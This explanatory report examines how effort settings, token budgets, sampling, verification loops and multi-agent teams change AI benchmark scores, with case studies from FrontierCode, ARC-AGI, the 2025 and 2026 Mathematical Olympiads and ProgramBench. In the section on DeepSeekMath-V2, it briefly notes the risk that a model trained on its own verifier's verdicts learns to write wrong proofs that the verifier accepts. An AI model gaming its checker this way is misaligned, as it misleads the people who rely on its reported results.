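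The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists five effort levels for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its test results, plots the pass rate on FrontierCode at different effort levels against the average number of tokens per task. On the 50 hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3% at xhigh, compared with 13.4% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

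Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort, so its score on the hardest tasks at medium must be above 13.4%, the best Opus 4.8 managed at any level. This is a stronger claim than a comparison at one setting, because the ranking doesn't depend on choosing a setting that suits one of the models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are harder to rank, because Opus 4.8 scored higher but Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens.

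GPT-5.5 also has two published scores on these 50 tasks. Lu and colleagues report 6.3%, its score at its best effort level, and Anthropic reports 5.7% at xhigh. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 does slightly better at a lower effort level, although the two sets of runs could also differ by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists each model at its best level. Reporting scores this way slightly favours models with many levels, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a little too high.

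More effort can also lower a score when a test has a time limit. Anthropic ran most of its benchmarks at max effort, but it reports Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, at high effort. It also changed the scaffold for this test, because at xhigh the old one had run out of time 2.7 times as often. Part of the cause was how the old scaffold waited for commands to finish, which is unrelated to the model's reasoning.

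Even at a fixed effort level, a model's name does not always identify one set of weights. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the public safeguards, scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 scored 84.3% because the safeguards stopped it in 20.9% of its attempts and passed the rest of the task to the older Opus 4.8, so its score partly measures that model.

### Token budgets

An effort setting changes how much a model tends to write, while a token budget determines when the evaluator stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Whenever a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote, so the run could continue beyond the context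 window. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs it was told whether each answer was right.

From these runs they drew a curve of the share of runs that had submitted a right answer by the time they had used t tokens:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, s_i is 1 if run i ever submits a correct answer and 0 otherwise, κ_i is the number of tokens it had used by then, and 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 when κ_i is at most t. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 9 million tokens, the score is 20% at a budget of one million, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. All five runs finish before anyone picks a budget, so one experiment gives the whole curve.

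Some benchmarks gained a lot beyond the budget that evaluators normally allow, and others gained almost nothing.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
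| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because the usual token limits already include most of the improvement. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench scores stay flat with more tokens, at least with this scaffold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

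A curve of this kind can never fall, because it counts a run as successful from the first right answer onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, the solve rate dropped on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench. A long run with many submissions is in this respect a best-of-n procedure inside a single instance, with the answer key as the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not.

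McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Several runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where each question stands alone. They helped least on tasks where the model edits files or writes programs over many steps, probably because each new run must repeat the groundwork. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that gains from extra run-time computing depend on the task and on the search or verification strategy.

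Computer security tasks show the steadiest gains. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average. Further progress gets expensive because each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. In another experiment, on simulated attacks against whole networks, AISI raised the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens and found gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

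The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest recent models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. AISI had kept the lower cap in earlier work because the models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon, and a common cap at least made them comparable.

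Despite these averages, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Security and software are the only fields in which AISI has tested the link between a task's length and the tokens it requires. In both, an agent can run its own code and see whether it works.

### What the 87.5% describes

"o3 scored 87.5%" can mean that o3-preview's weights had the ability to solve seven in eight such puzzles, and that 6 samples were too few to show all of it. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows this reading if drawing 1,024 samples counts as a suitable background condition. ARC Prize also gave a reason to credit the model, arguing that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to such scores. But The Decoder quotes ARC Prize as saying that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC-AGI and "would not represent true intelligence". If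 drawing enough samples always counts as a suitable condition, it becomes too easy to credit the weights with an ability. And if a separate evaluator model chose the answers, that model deserves part of the credit.

On a narrower reading, the 87.5% is the score of one configuration, made up of o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task of about 56,000 tokens each, and OpenAI's undisclosed way of combining them. This is hard to dispute, but it makes the 75.7% the score of a different system and gives no prediction for 500 samples. Outsiders also can't check the score by running the configuration again, because OpenAI never released those weights. Still, readers who took the score this way would not have expected 87.5% from the o3 they could use in April 2025.

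McFadyen and colleagues argue for describing a model by its score as a function of the budget. On that view, o3-preview has no single score on ARC-AGI-1, and 75.7% and 87.5% are two measured points on its curve. If each doubling of the samples raised the score by the same amount, the model would have scored about 82% with 80 samples, which OpenAI could test. Beyond 1,024 samples, the prediction depends on how the system combined them. The score from a vote would eventually level off, while a reliable verifier would keep finding rare successes. The same weights would therefore have a different curve under a different rule for using tokens.

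## Who won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a model or a procedure?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. In July 2025, gold required 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored exactly 35.

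Later that month, two researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model already available to the public, had also solved five of the six problems. They had it check and repair its own proofs in a loop, without training it further.

### Selecting a proof without a grader

An IMO solution is a proof, so voting on final answers can't identify a good solution. In Problem 1 of the 2025 contest, n straight lines together cover a triangular grid of points, and contestants had to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. A contestant can guess this from small cases, but most of the marks are for the proof.

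People check the proofs at the contest. The organisers write a marking scheme for each problem in advance, according to Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Each country's team leader then meets the host country's graders, called coordinators, to agree on a score. Clean proofs that take an expected approach are quick to score. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, messy, non-standard proofs take longer because the coordinators have to decide how big each gap is.

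A computer can check proofs written in Lean, and the start-up Harmonic's system produced such proofs for five of the 2025 problems. But people first have to translate the problems into a form these systems can read, and the systems needed days. A system that works in ordinary language has to rely on a language model's judgement, so its score depends on how well that model can distinguish sound proofs from merely plausible ones.

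### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed

OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced his team's result in a thread that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Luong and Lockhart (2025) give Google DeepMind's account in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
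| Method at run time | "Test-time compute scaling", meaning a larger inference budget | "Parallel thinking", which explores and combines several solutions at once |
| Training | General-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Reinforcement learning with extra theorem-proving data |
| Help in the prompt | None mentioned | A collection of good solutions and general hints on IMO problems |
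| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Attempts, tokens and cost per problem | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| How the system settled on one proof | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's model submitted nothing for Problem 6. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of an interview with Wei and two colleagues, says the model reported that it could not solve the problem. So something in the system could distinguish a finished proof from an unfinished one, but OpenAI did not say whether this ability came from the model's training or from a separate verifier.

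Google's result has the stronger grading. The IMO confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review did not cover the system, the process or the model. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader objected even to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few coordinators is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between AI systems when the competing teams choose their own test conditions.

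Comparisons with the students have a similar problem. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that models often use best-of-n, which she compares to several students working separately and then meeting to choose the one solution they will submit. Human scores would probably rise too if students could do this.

Both companies changed the weights and the procedure at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 35 points came from the training, the extra computing, or the way the system combined its attempts. The closest thing to a controlled comparison used public models.

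### Public models with best-of-32

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new contests before the problems can enter training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave six public models the IMO problems, and they added GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in August.

To produce one answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and chose among them in a knockout tournament, judging each pair itself. Balunovic and colleagues repeated this four times for each of the six problems, so each model wrote 768 proofs and submitted 24. Two human judges independently marked each submitted proof without knowing which model had written it.

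The table shows the average points for three of the models. The difficulty ratings are Evan Chen's. On his scale, a 5 is easy for this contest and a 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
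| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |

Even GPT-5 fell short of the 19 points needed for a bronze medal, and its 24 proofs cost about $200. The tournament used to select proofs had already helped a great deal. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. This is a rough guess from a partial reading, but it suggests that these models would have looked hopeless at the IMO under the weakest procedure, a single attempt.

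The model that picks the winning proof misses the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the proofs. The judge also found that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors.

### A loop of checking and repair

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 without changing their weights. In each run, one model carries out the whole six-step procedure, as both solver and verifier, with no web search, code or other tools.

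1. The model writes a first solution. The prompt ranks rigour above reaching a final answer, and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews that solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, the model acts as a strict grader and writes a bug report. It sorts the flaws into critical errors, which break the logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It must not fix anything.
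4. An optional call goes through the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution in the light of the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to make the point clearer. The process then returns to step 3.
6. The process accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times in five, and rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after repeated repairs.

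Huang and Yang run all of this "some number of times", in parallel or one after another.

Step 2 exists because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning in one call, and it nearly always used them up in step 1. Huang and Yang think a typical IMO problem needs more. Drawing 32 separate proofs doesn't get around the limit, because each attempt starts from nothing. The loop passes unfinished work on to the next call, so it uses its budget serially, in AISI's sense, and can end with a proof that no single call could have written.

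The five checks in step 6 make an accepted proof more likely to be right. Suppose that one candidate proof in fifty is right, and that a single check passes 80% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. After one check, only 5% of the accepted proofs are right. If the five checks err independently, a right proof passes all five 33% of the time and a wrong one 0.24% of the time, so 73% of the accepted proofs are right. But the procedure also rejects about two in three right proofs, so it needs more runs to find one that passes.

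These numbers are only an illustration, since Huang and Yang have no measurements of their verifier. They say, based on long use, that it seldom misses a critical error and that another run will very likely catch one it has missed. It also flags gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps. If the model accepts some wrong proof every time, five checks of that proof are no better than one.

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6 with each of the three models. Five perfect solutions earn 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%, but Huang and Yang report about 85.7%, which is 36 points. They compare this with best-of-32 scores of 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Grok 4. The Grok 4 score equals 9 points, but the table in *MathArena* lists 5, so the two scores may come from different runs.

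Problem 2 shows the difference most clearly. GPT-5 and Gemini each scored zero on it in four tournaments, but both solved it in the pipeline.

### Hints, reruns and graders

For their first solutions, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) on Problem 2. They argued that such general hints only narrow the search. This understates how much the first hint revealed, because the main step of Evan Chen's reference solution to Problem 1 uses induction to reduce the problem to the case of three lines. But the hints weren't necessary. Huang and Yang later removed them, changed nothing else and still got solutions to both problems, though this took more computing and they don't say how much. They used no hints with Grok 4 or GPT-5.

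More seriously, Huang and Yang don't say how many runs they did. Given enough runs, even a pipeline that usually fails is likely to solve a problem at least once. MathArena averaged the scores of all four proofs it got for a problem, which estimates what to expect from a submission. Huang and Yang show one solution that worked, which establishes only that their pipeline can solve the problem.

How much this matters depends on who decided when to stop. If the process stopped at the first proof to pass all five checks, the extra runs are part of the procedure, and a contestant without an answer key could have used it too. If a person looked over several accepted proofs and published the correct one, that person was the final verifier. Huang and Yang write that they "hope" the model will either produce a correct solution or report failure, but they don't say how often it accepted a wrong proof.

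They name no outside grader for the IMO solutions. They published every proof in full, so any mathematician can check them, but a correct proof doesn't show how many wrong ones came before it. In August 2025, when the result covered only Gemini, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* noted that nobody had preregistered or independently verified it. Epoch AI still thought the result agreed with the rest of the evidence.

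MathArena independently ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which also asks for proofs and took place after Huang and Yang had released the code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. This is better evidence for the pipeline than the IMO result because other people ran and evaluated the system on new problems. However, it is a different contest, and Gemini could already earn more than half the points without the pipeline.

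The GPT-5 result is also in some doubt because OpenAI released the model after the IMO, so its training data might have included the solutions. Huang and Yang reply that any leak would have raised MathArena's baseline as well. That answers the doubt only if both procedures are equally good at recovering a partly memorized solution, and a long loop of repairs might be better at it. Gemini and Grok 4 came out before the contest, so their results don't have this problem.

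### Training a model to check itself

Huang and Yang used a prompt to make a model act as a verifier, whereas in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. Shao's team started with a model that looks for flaws in proofs and used a second check, which they call meta-verification, to find out whether the flaws it reported were real. Step 4 of Huang and Yang's pipeline makes the same check using only a prompt.

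Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train the proof-writing model, rewarding the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the model improved, its proofs became harder to check, so they used more computing to check each one. They trained the verifier on the resulting verdicts, with no human marking, and the improved verifier in turn helped improve the proof-writing model.

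This kind of training moves part of the procedure into the weights, so a single instance can do some of the criticism and repair that Huang and Yang had to organise from outside. The outside procedure was still needed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training Nvidia's Nemotron models for Olympiad mathematics, describes DeepSeek's system as a "high-compute search setup", in which the trained verifier gets a large inference budget of its own. A model that learns from its own verdicts may also learn to write proofs that its verifier accepts even when they are wrong. Meta-verification guards against a different error, in which the verifier invents flaws.

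*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, the leading mathematics contest for American undergraduates. Its scaffold had a specially trained model write many proofs in parallel, then scored them and merged the results, without sending criticism back for another draft.

### The 2026 claims

A year later, several companies claimed the full 42 points. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems at the IMO in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit solutions within a time limit without human help, and sent them to the IMO's organisers for grading.

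Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, so one of the tested systems came from the same company as the graders. A language model's grading of a proof is much weaker evidence than an IMO coordinator's, and the same grading mistakes could affect all four scores.

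The grading of the two Chinese systems seems sound, based on the companies' statements and Jurnalul's report. But you can't tell from correct proofs what procedure produced them. The Straits Times doesn't report the number of attempts or the inference budget for either system, so separating the model's contribution from the procedure's is as hard for the 2026 scores as for the 2025 ones.

### The same weights under different procedures

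Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on the 2025 problems using three procedures with the same weights. Single proofs probably earned less than 10% of the points, the best of 32 earned about 32%, and a loop of checking and repair eventually solved five of the six problems. The last result is the least certain because the number of runs is unknown, though the test on the university contest makes the gain hard to dismiss. MathArena's scores, though carefully produced, would have misled anyone trying to find out in July 2025 whether public models could solve IMO problems.

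Huang and Yang conclude that the pipeline turns "latent capabilities" of the models into rigorous proofs. The case for this reading is that the same weights produced all the mathematics, from the first draft to the last bug report. The pipeline contributed general instructions, more tokens and a strict rule for accepting a proof.

Some of the gain may also have come from getting the models to attempt a proof. Balunovic and colleagues found that many of Grok 4's first responses were very short and often gave only a final answer. By Harding and Sharadin's test these hardly count as attempts at a proof, so Grok's 5 points are weak evidence of how well it proves things when it tries. Huang and Yang's prompt demands a complete argument, and their verifier rejects an answer without one. With both in place, Grok went from last of the three models to level with the others.

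The 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50, so systems of quite different strength would all have solved five. The three models' equal scores therefore don't show that they were equally good, or that their pipelines matched the unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed little new ability and that the real achievement was reliability. The companies' models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Without a count of Huang and Yang's failed attempts, we can't tell whether their pipelines were as reliable.

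The procedure did not help on Problem 6, which asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Gemini, run in the pipeline, gave the obvious answer, 4048, and tried to prove that no smaller number would work, though much better arrangements exist. The proof relied on a false claim about where a tile can lie, so rewording could not have fixed it.

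Huang and Yang also tested only three of the strongest models of the time, so it isn't clear how good a model has to be before checking and repair help. They didn't run a version that used the same number of tokens without the verifier, so we can't yet tell how much of the gain over best-of-32 came from the criticism in the loop and how much from the longer reasoning that the loop allowed.

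## When does an orchestrated team beat a single agent on a long task?

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, a solver and a checker passed one proof back and forth, and both worked on the whole problem. Other tasks, such as rebuilding a large program or collecting everything known about a company, consist of many separate pieces, and a team can give each piece to a different agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a third way to use inference compute, besides letting one agent work longer and running several independent attempts. The team divides a single attempt among its members and then has to fit the pieces together.

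### Team designs

Most teams follow one of four designs, which Kim and Liu (2026) define in the Google research blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The turn counts in the table come from the study the post describes, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Design | Where messages pass | How the team arrives at one answer | Average turns per task |
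|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nowhere | The agent answers | 7.2 |
| Independent | From each agent to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the results | 11.4 |
| Decentralised (peers) | Between all agents | The agents debate until they agree | 26.1 |
| Centralised (lead and workers) | Between the lead and each worker | The lead checks and merges the workers' results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | Between lead and workers, and between some workers | The lead merges results that workers have compared | 44.3 |

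If each agent may take ten steps, three independent agents can make at most 30 model calls. If a lead agent sends three workers through two rounds of work, the workers can make up to 60 calls, and the lead makes its own as well. Under a fixed budget, every additional agent leaves fewer steps for the others. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little budget left for its own reasoning.

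### One task in a lead-and-workers team

Samway and colleagues ran their teams on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with the documentation. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests check the result. One target is ripgrep, a tool for searching text files. A team might handle it like this:

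1. The lead receives the whole task, tries the program a few times and decides what it needs to find out.
2. It calls a delegation tool with a written subtask, such as finding out how ripgrep decides which files to skip. The scaffold starts a worker with a fresh context window. The worker sees this subtask, but neither the full task nor the other workers' text.
3. Several workers run the program on many inputs at the same time.
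4. Each worker's final report enters the lead's context window, without the commands and dead ends behind it. The lead can resume a worker with a follow-up question, and that worker still has its own history.
5. The lead writes the new program from the reports, tests it and submits it.

The lead can also mistime step 4. A lead that had minimal instructions and could keep working while its workers ran often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. These teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. Telling the lead to collect every report first removed the difference.

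### What a separate context window gains and loses

The workers in step 3 may run hundreds of commands, and the lead reads only what they found. A single agent would have to keep all the commands and their output in one window. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, measured how quickly such a window fills with irrelevant material. They examined 193 single-agent runs on command-line tasks and had GPT-5.5 judge which earlier steps the agent needed at each point. Over a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, but the number of relevant ones grew only from 1.4 to 3, and their share fell from 33% to 14%.

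Shen and colleagues then ran six team designs on the same tasks and found that separate context windows alone did not solve the problem. The teams' steps went off track two to five times as often as the single agent's, nearly always because an agent repeated something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, and the share was highest in the systems that compressed messages most. Newly started workers also lacked background, and their tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often in the first two steps as later. A language model made these judgements too, so the exact ratios are less certain than the overall pattern.

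Two companies reached opposite conclusions about this trade-off in June 2025. Anthropic described its research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 started workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search the web in parallel. The system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. It used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times the single agent's tokens, and we can't tell from this comparison how much a single agent would have gained from the same increase.

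Cognition argued in the same month that developers should avoid such teams. Its example was a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, for which one worker builds the background and another builds the bird. The background comes out in the style of a different game, and the bird doesn't match it. Each worker has made reasonable choices that the other cannot see, and the lead has to combine the results. Cognition preferred a single agent that has the full history at every step, with another model to compress that history when it gets too long.

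The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A lead agent can combine facts from different web pages even if the workers that found them knew nothing of one another, but the pieces of a program have to work together. Anthropic itself said at the time that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did.

### The agent-scaling study

Kim and colleagues tested this difference on a larger scale. In the latest version of their study, they combined the five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. One Anthropic model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All designs used the same prompts and tools. To match the budgets, the experimenters gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent proportionally more.

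| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest reported team result | Lowest reported team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
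| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% on Finance-Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all six benchmarks and four team designs was −0.3%.

The runs show why the results differ so much. When judging a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and continued one search at a time without investigating broadly enough. The centralised team divided the work into questions that don't depend on one another's answers. One worker took news and regulation, another the filings and another the effect on operations, and the lead combined their findings.

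PlanCraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the last agent did necessary work, while the others used up budget on messages.

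The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues state that all designs used the same total of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). If the totals were equal, these rates should be nearly equal too. By that measure, the centralised teams seem to have used about three times as many tokens, which would make the losses on PlanCraft worse and the gains on Finance-Agent less impressive.

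#### Error amplification

Kim and Liu's article reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the runs, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause rather than the number of failed tasks. They also report that a team's failure rate was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. For example, an independent team failed 63% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once they controlled for the other measures of coordination, the amplification factor on its own no longer predicted performance (p = 0.66).

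The independent design's aggregator pasted the agents' results together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the design's poor scores are not evidence against best-of-n or voting.

#### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is, in simplified form, proportional to

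0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, each additional agent lowers the predicted score.

This threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be much higher or lower. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the −0.236 term was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor of success in general, which is a weaker claim than saturation.

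The threshold was better at forecasting. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, though each pair rests on only 20 tasks. However, a low single-agent score does not guarantee that a team will help. The single agent succeeded only 31.8% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, but a centralised team gained just 0.2%. On Workbench, the peers gained 5.6% even though the single agent scored far above the threshold.

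Adding the last two benchmarks also reduced the share of variation the regression explains, from 51% in January 2026 to 37%. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, no longer as a universal principle. Its title also marks a change of emphasis from January, when Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models "don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it".

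### Teams and single agents at equal cost

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used one small 7-billion-parameter model for every role. Their team had a planner that set subgoals, an executor that chose each action and a critic that stepped in when the executor got stuck. An automated search improved the prompts, using the same total number of model calls for the team's three prompts as for a single agent's one prompt.

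The test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. On 134 new tasks, the single agent succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%, compared with 65.7% for an agent with its original prompt. The team completed nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent completed seven that the team failed, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.80). With so few tasks separating them, the test could easily have missed a real gain of several points.

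The title slightly overstates the experiment's result, because budgets were equal only during the search for prompts. In the test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, so the team did not outperform the single agent even with 1.8 times the calls. But the team's search could try fewer prompts for the same money. In a variant that gave the team two to three times the calls, both scored 73.9%.

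Dylan and colleagues found that the search had left the planner's and the critic's prompts empty. Both roles still ran, hundreds of times in total, but did not change the executor's decisions. They were copies of the same weights working on the same short task, and had little to add. The study shows that dividing a small model into roles does not by itself improve performance. It is much weaker evidence about a large model whose workers each investigate something the lead has not seen.

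A Stanford study described in The Decoder's article *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* also found that the apparent advantage of teams came largely from using more computing power, with some important exceptions.

### Where coding teams gain from extra money

Samway and colleagues let budgets differ and asked which additional spending beyond a single agent raised the score most. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. Teams made up only of Sol agents beat a single Sol agent on ProgramBench but cost three to seven times as much. They were also usually slower, and teams whose lead waited for its workers took more than three times as long as the single agent.

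The prompts told some leads to delegate only planning, others only implementation or only verification, and others all three. Samway and colleagues then calculated the gain per dollar:

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

where R is the score and C the cost. With Sol workers, planning earned 3.8 points per additional $100, and no other choice earned more than 2.4. Teams that delegated only planning scored as well as teams that delegated everything, at half the cost. The teams that delegated everything made slightly more delegations before writing any code, and then another 830 that did not raise the score.

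Cheap workers made the difference larger. When a Sol lead used Luna workers for planning, each $100 added 51 points. When the same workers wrote code, the team scored below the single Sol agent, and each extra $100 lowered the score by 12 points. Sixteen Luna planners raised the score by 7.1% over the single agent, compared with 3.2% for two, while adding implementers and verifiers stopped helping after four. With sixteen planners, the team came within 1.4 points of the all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, though that figure comes from a single run.

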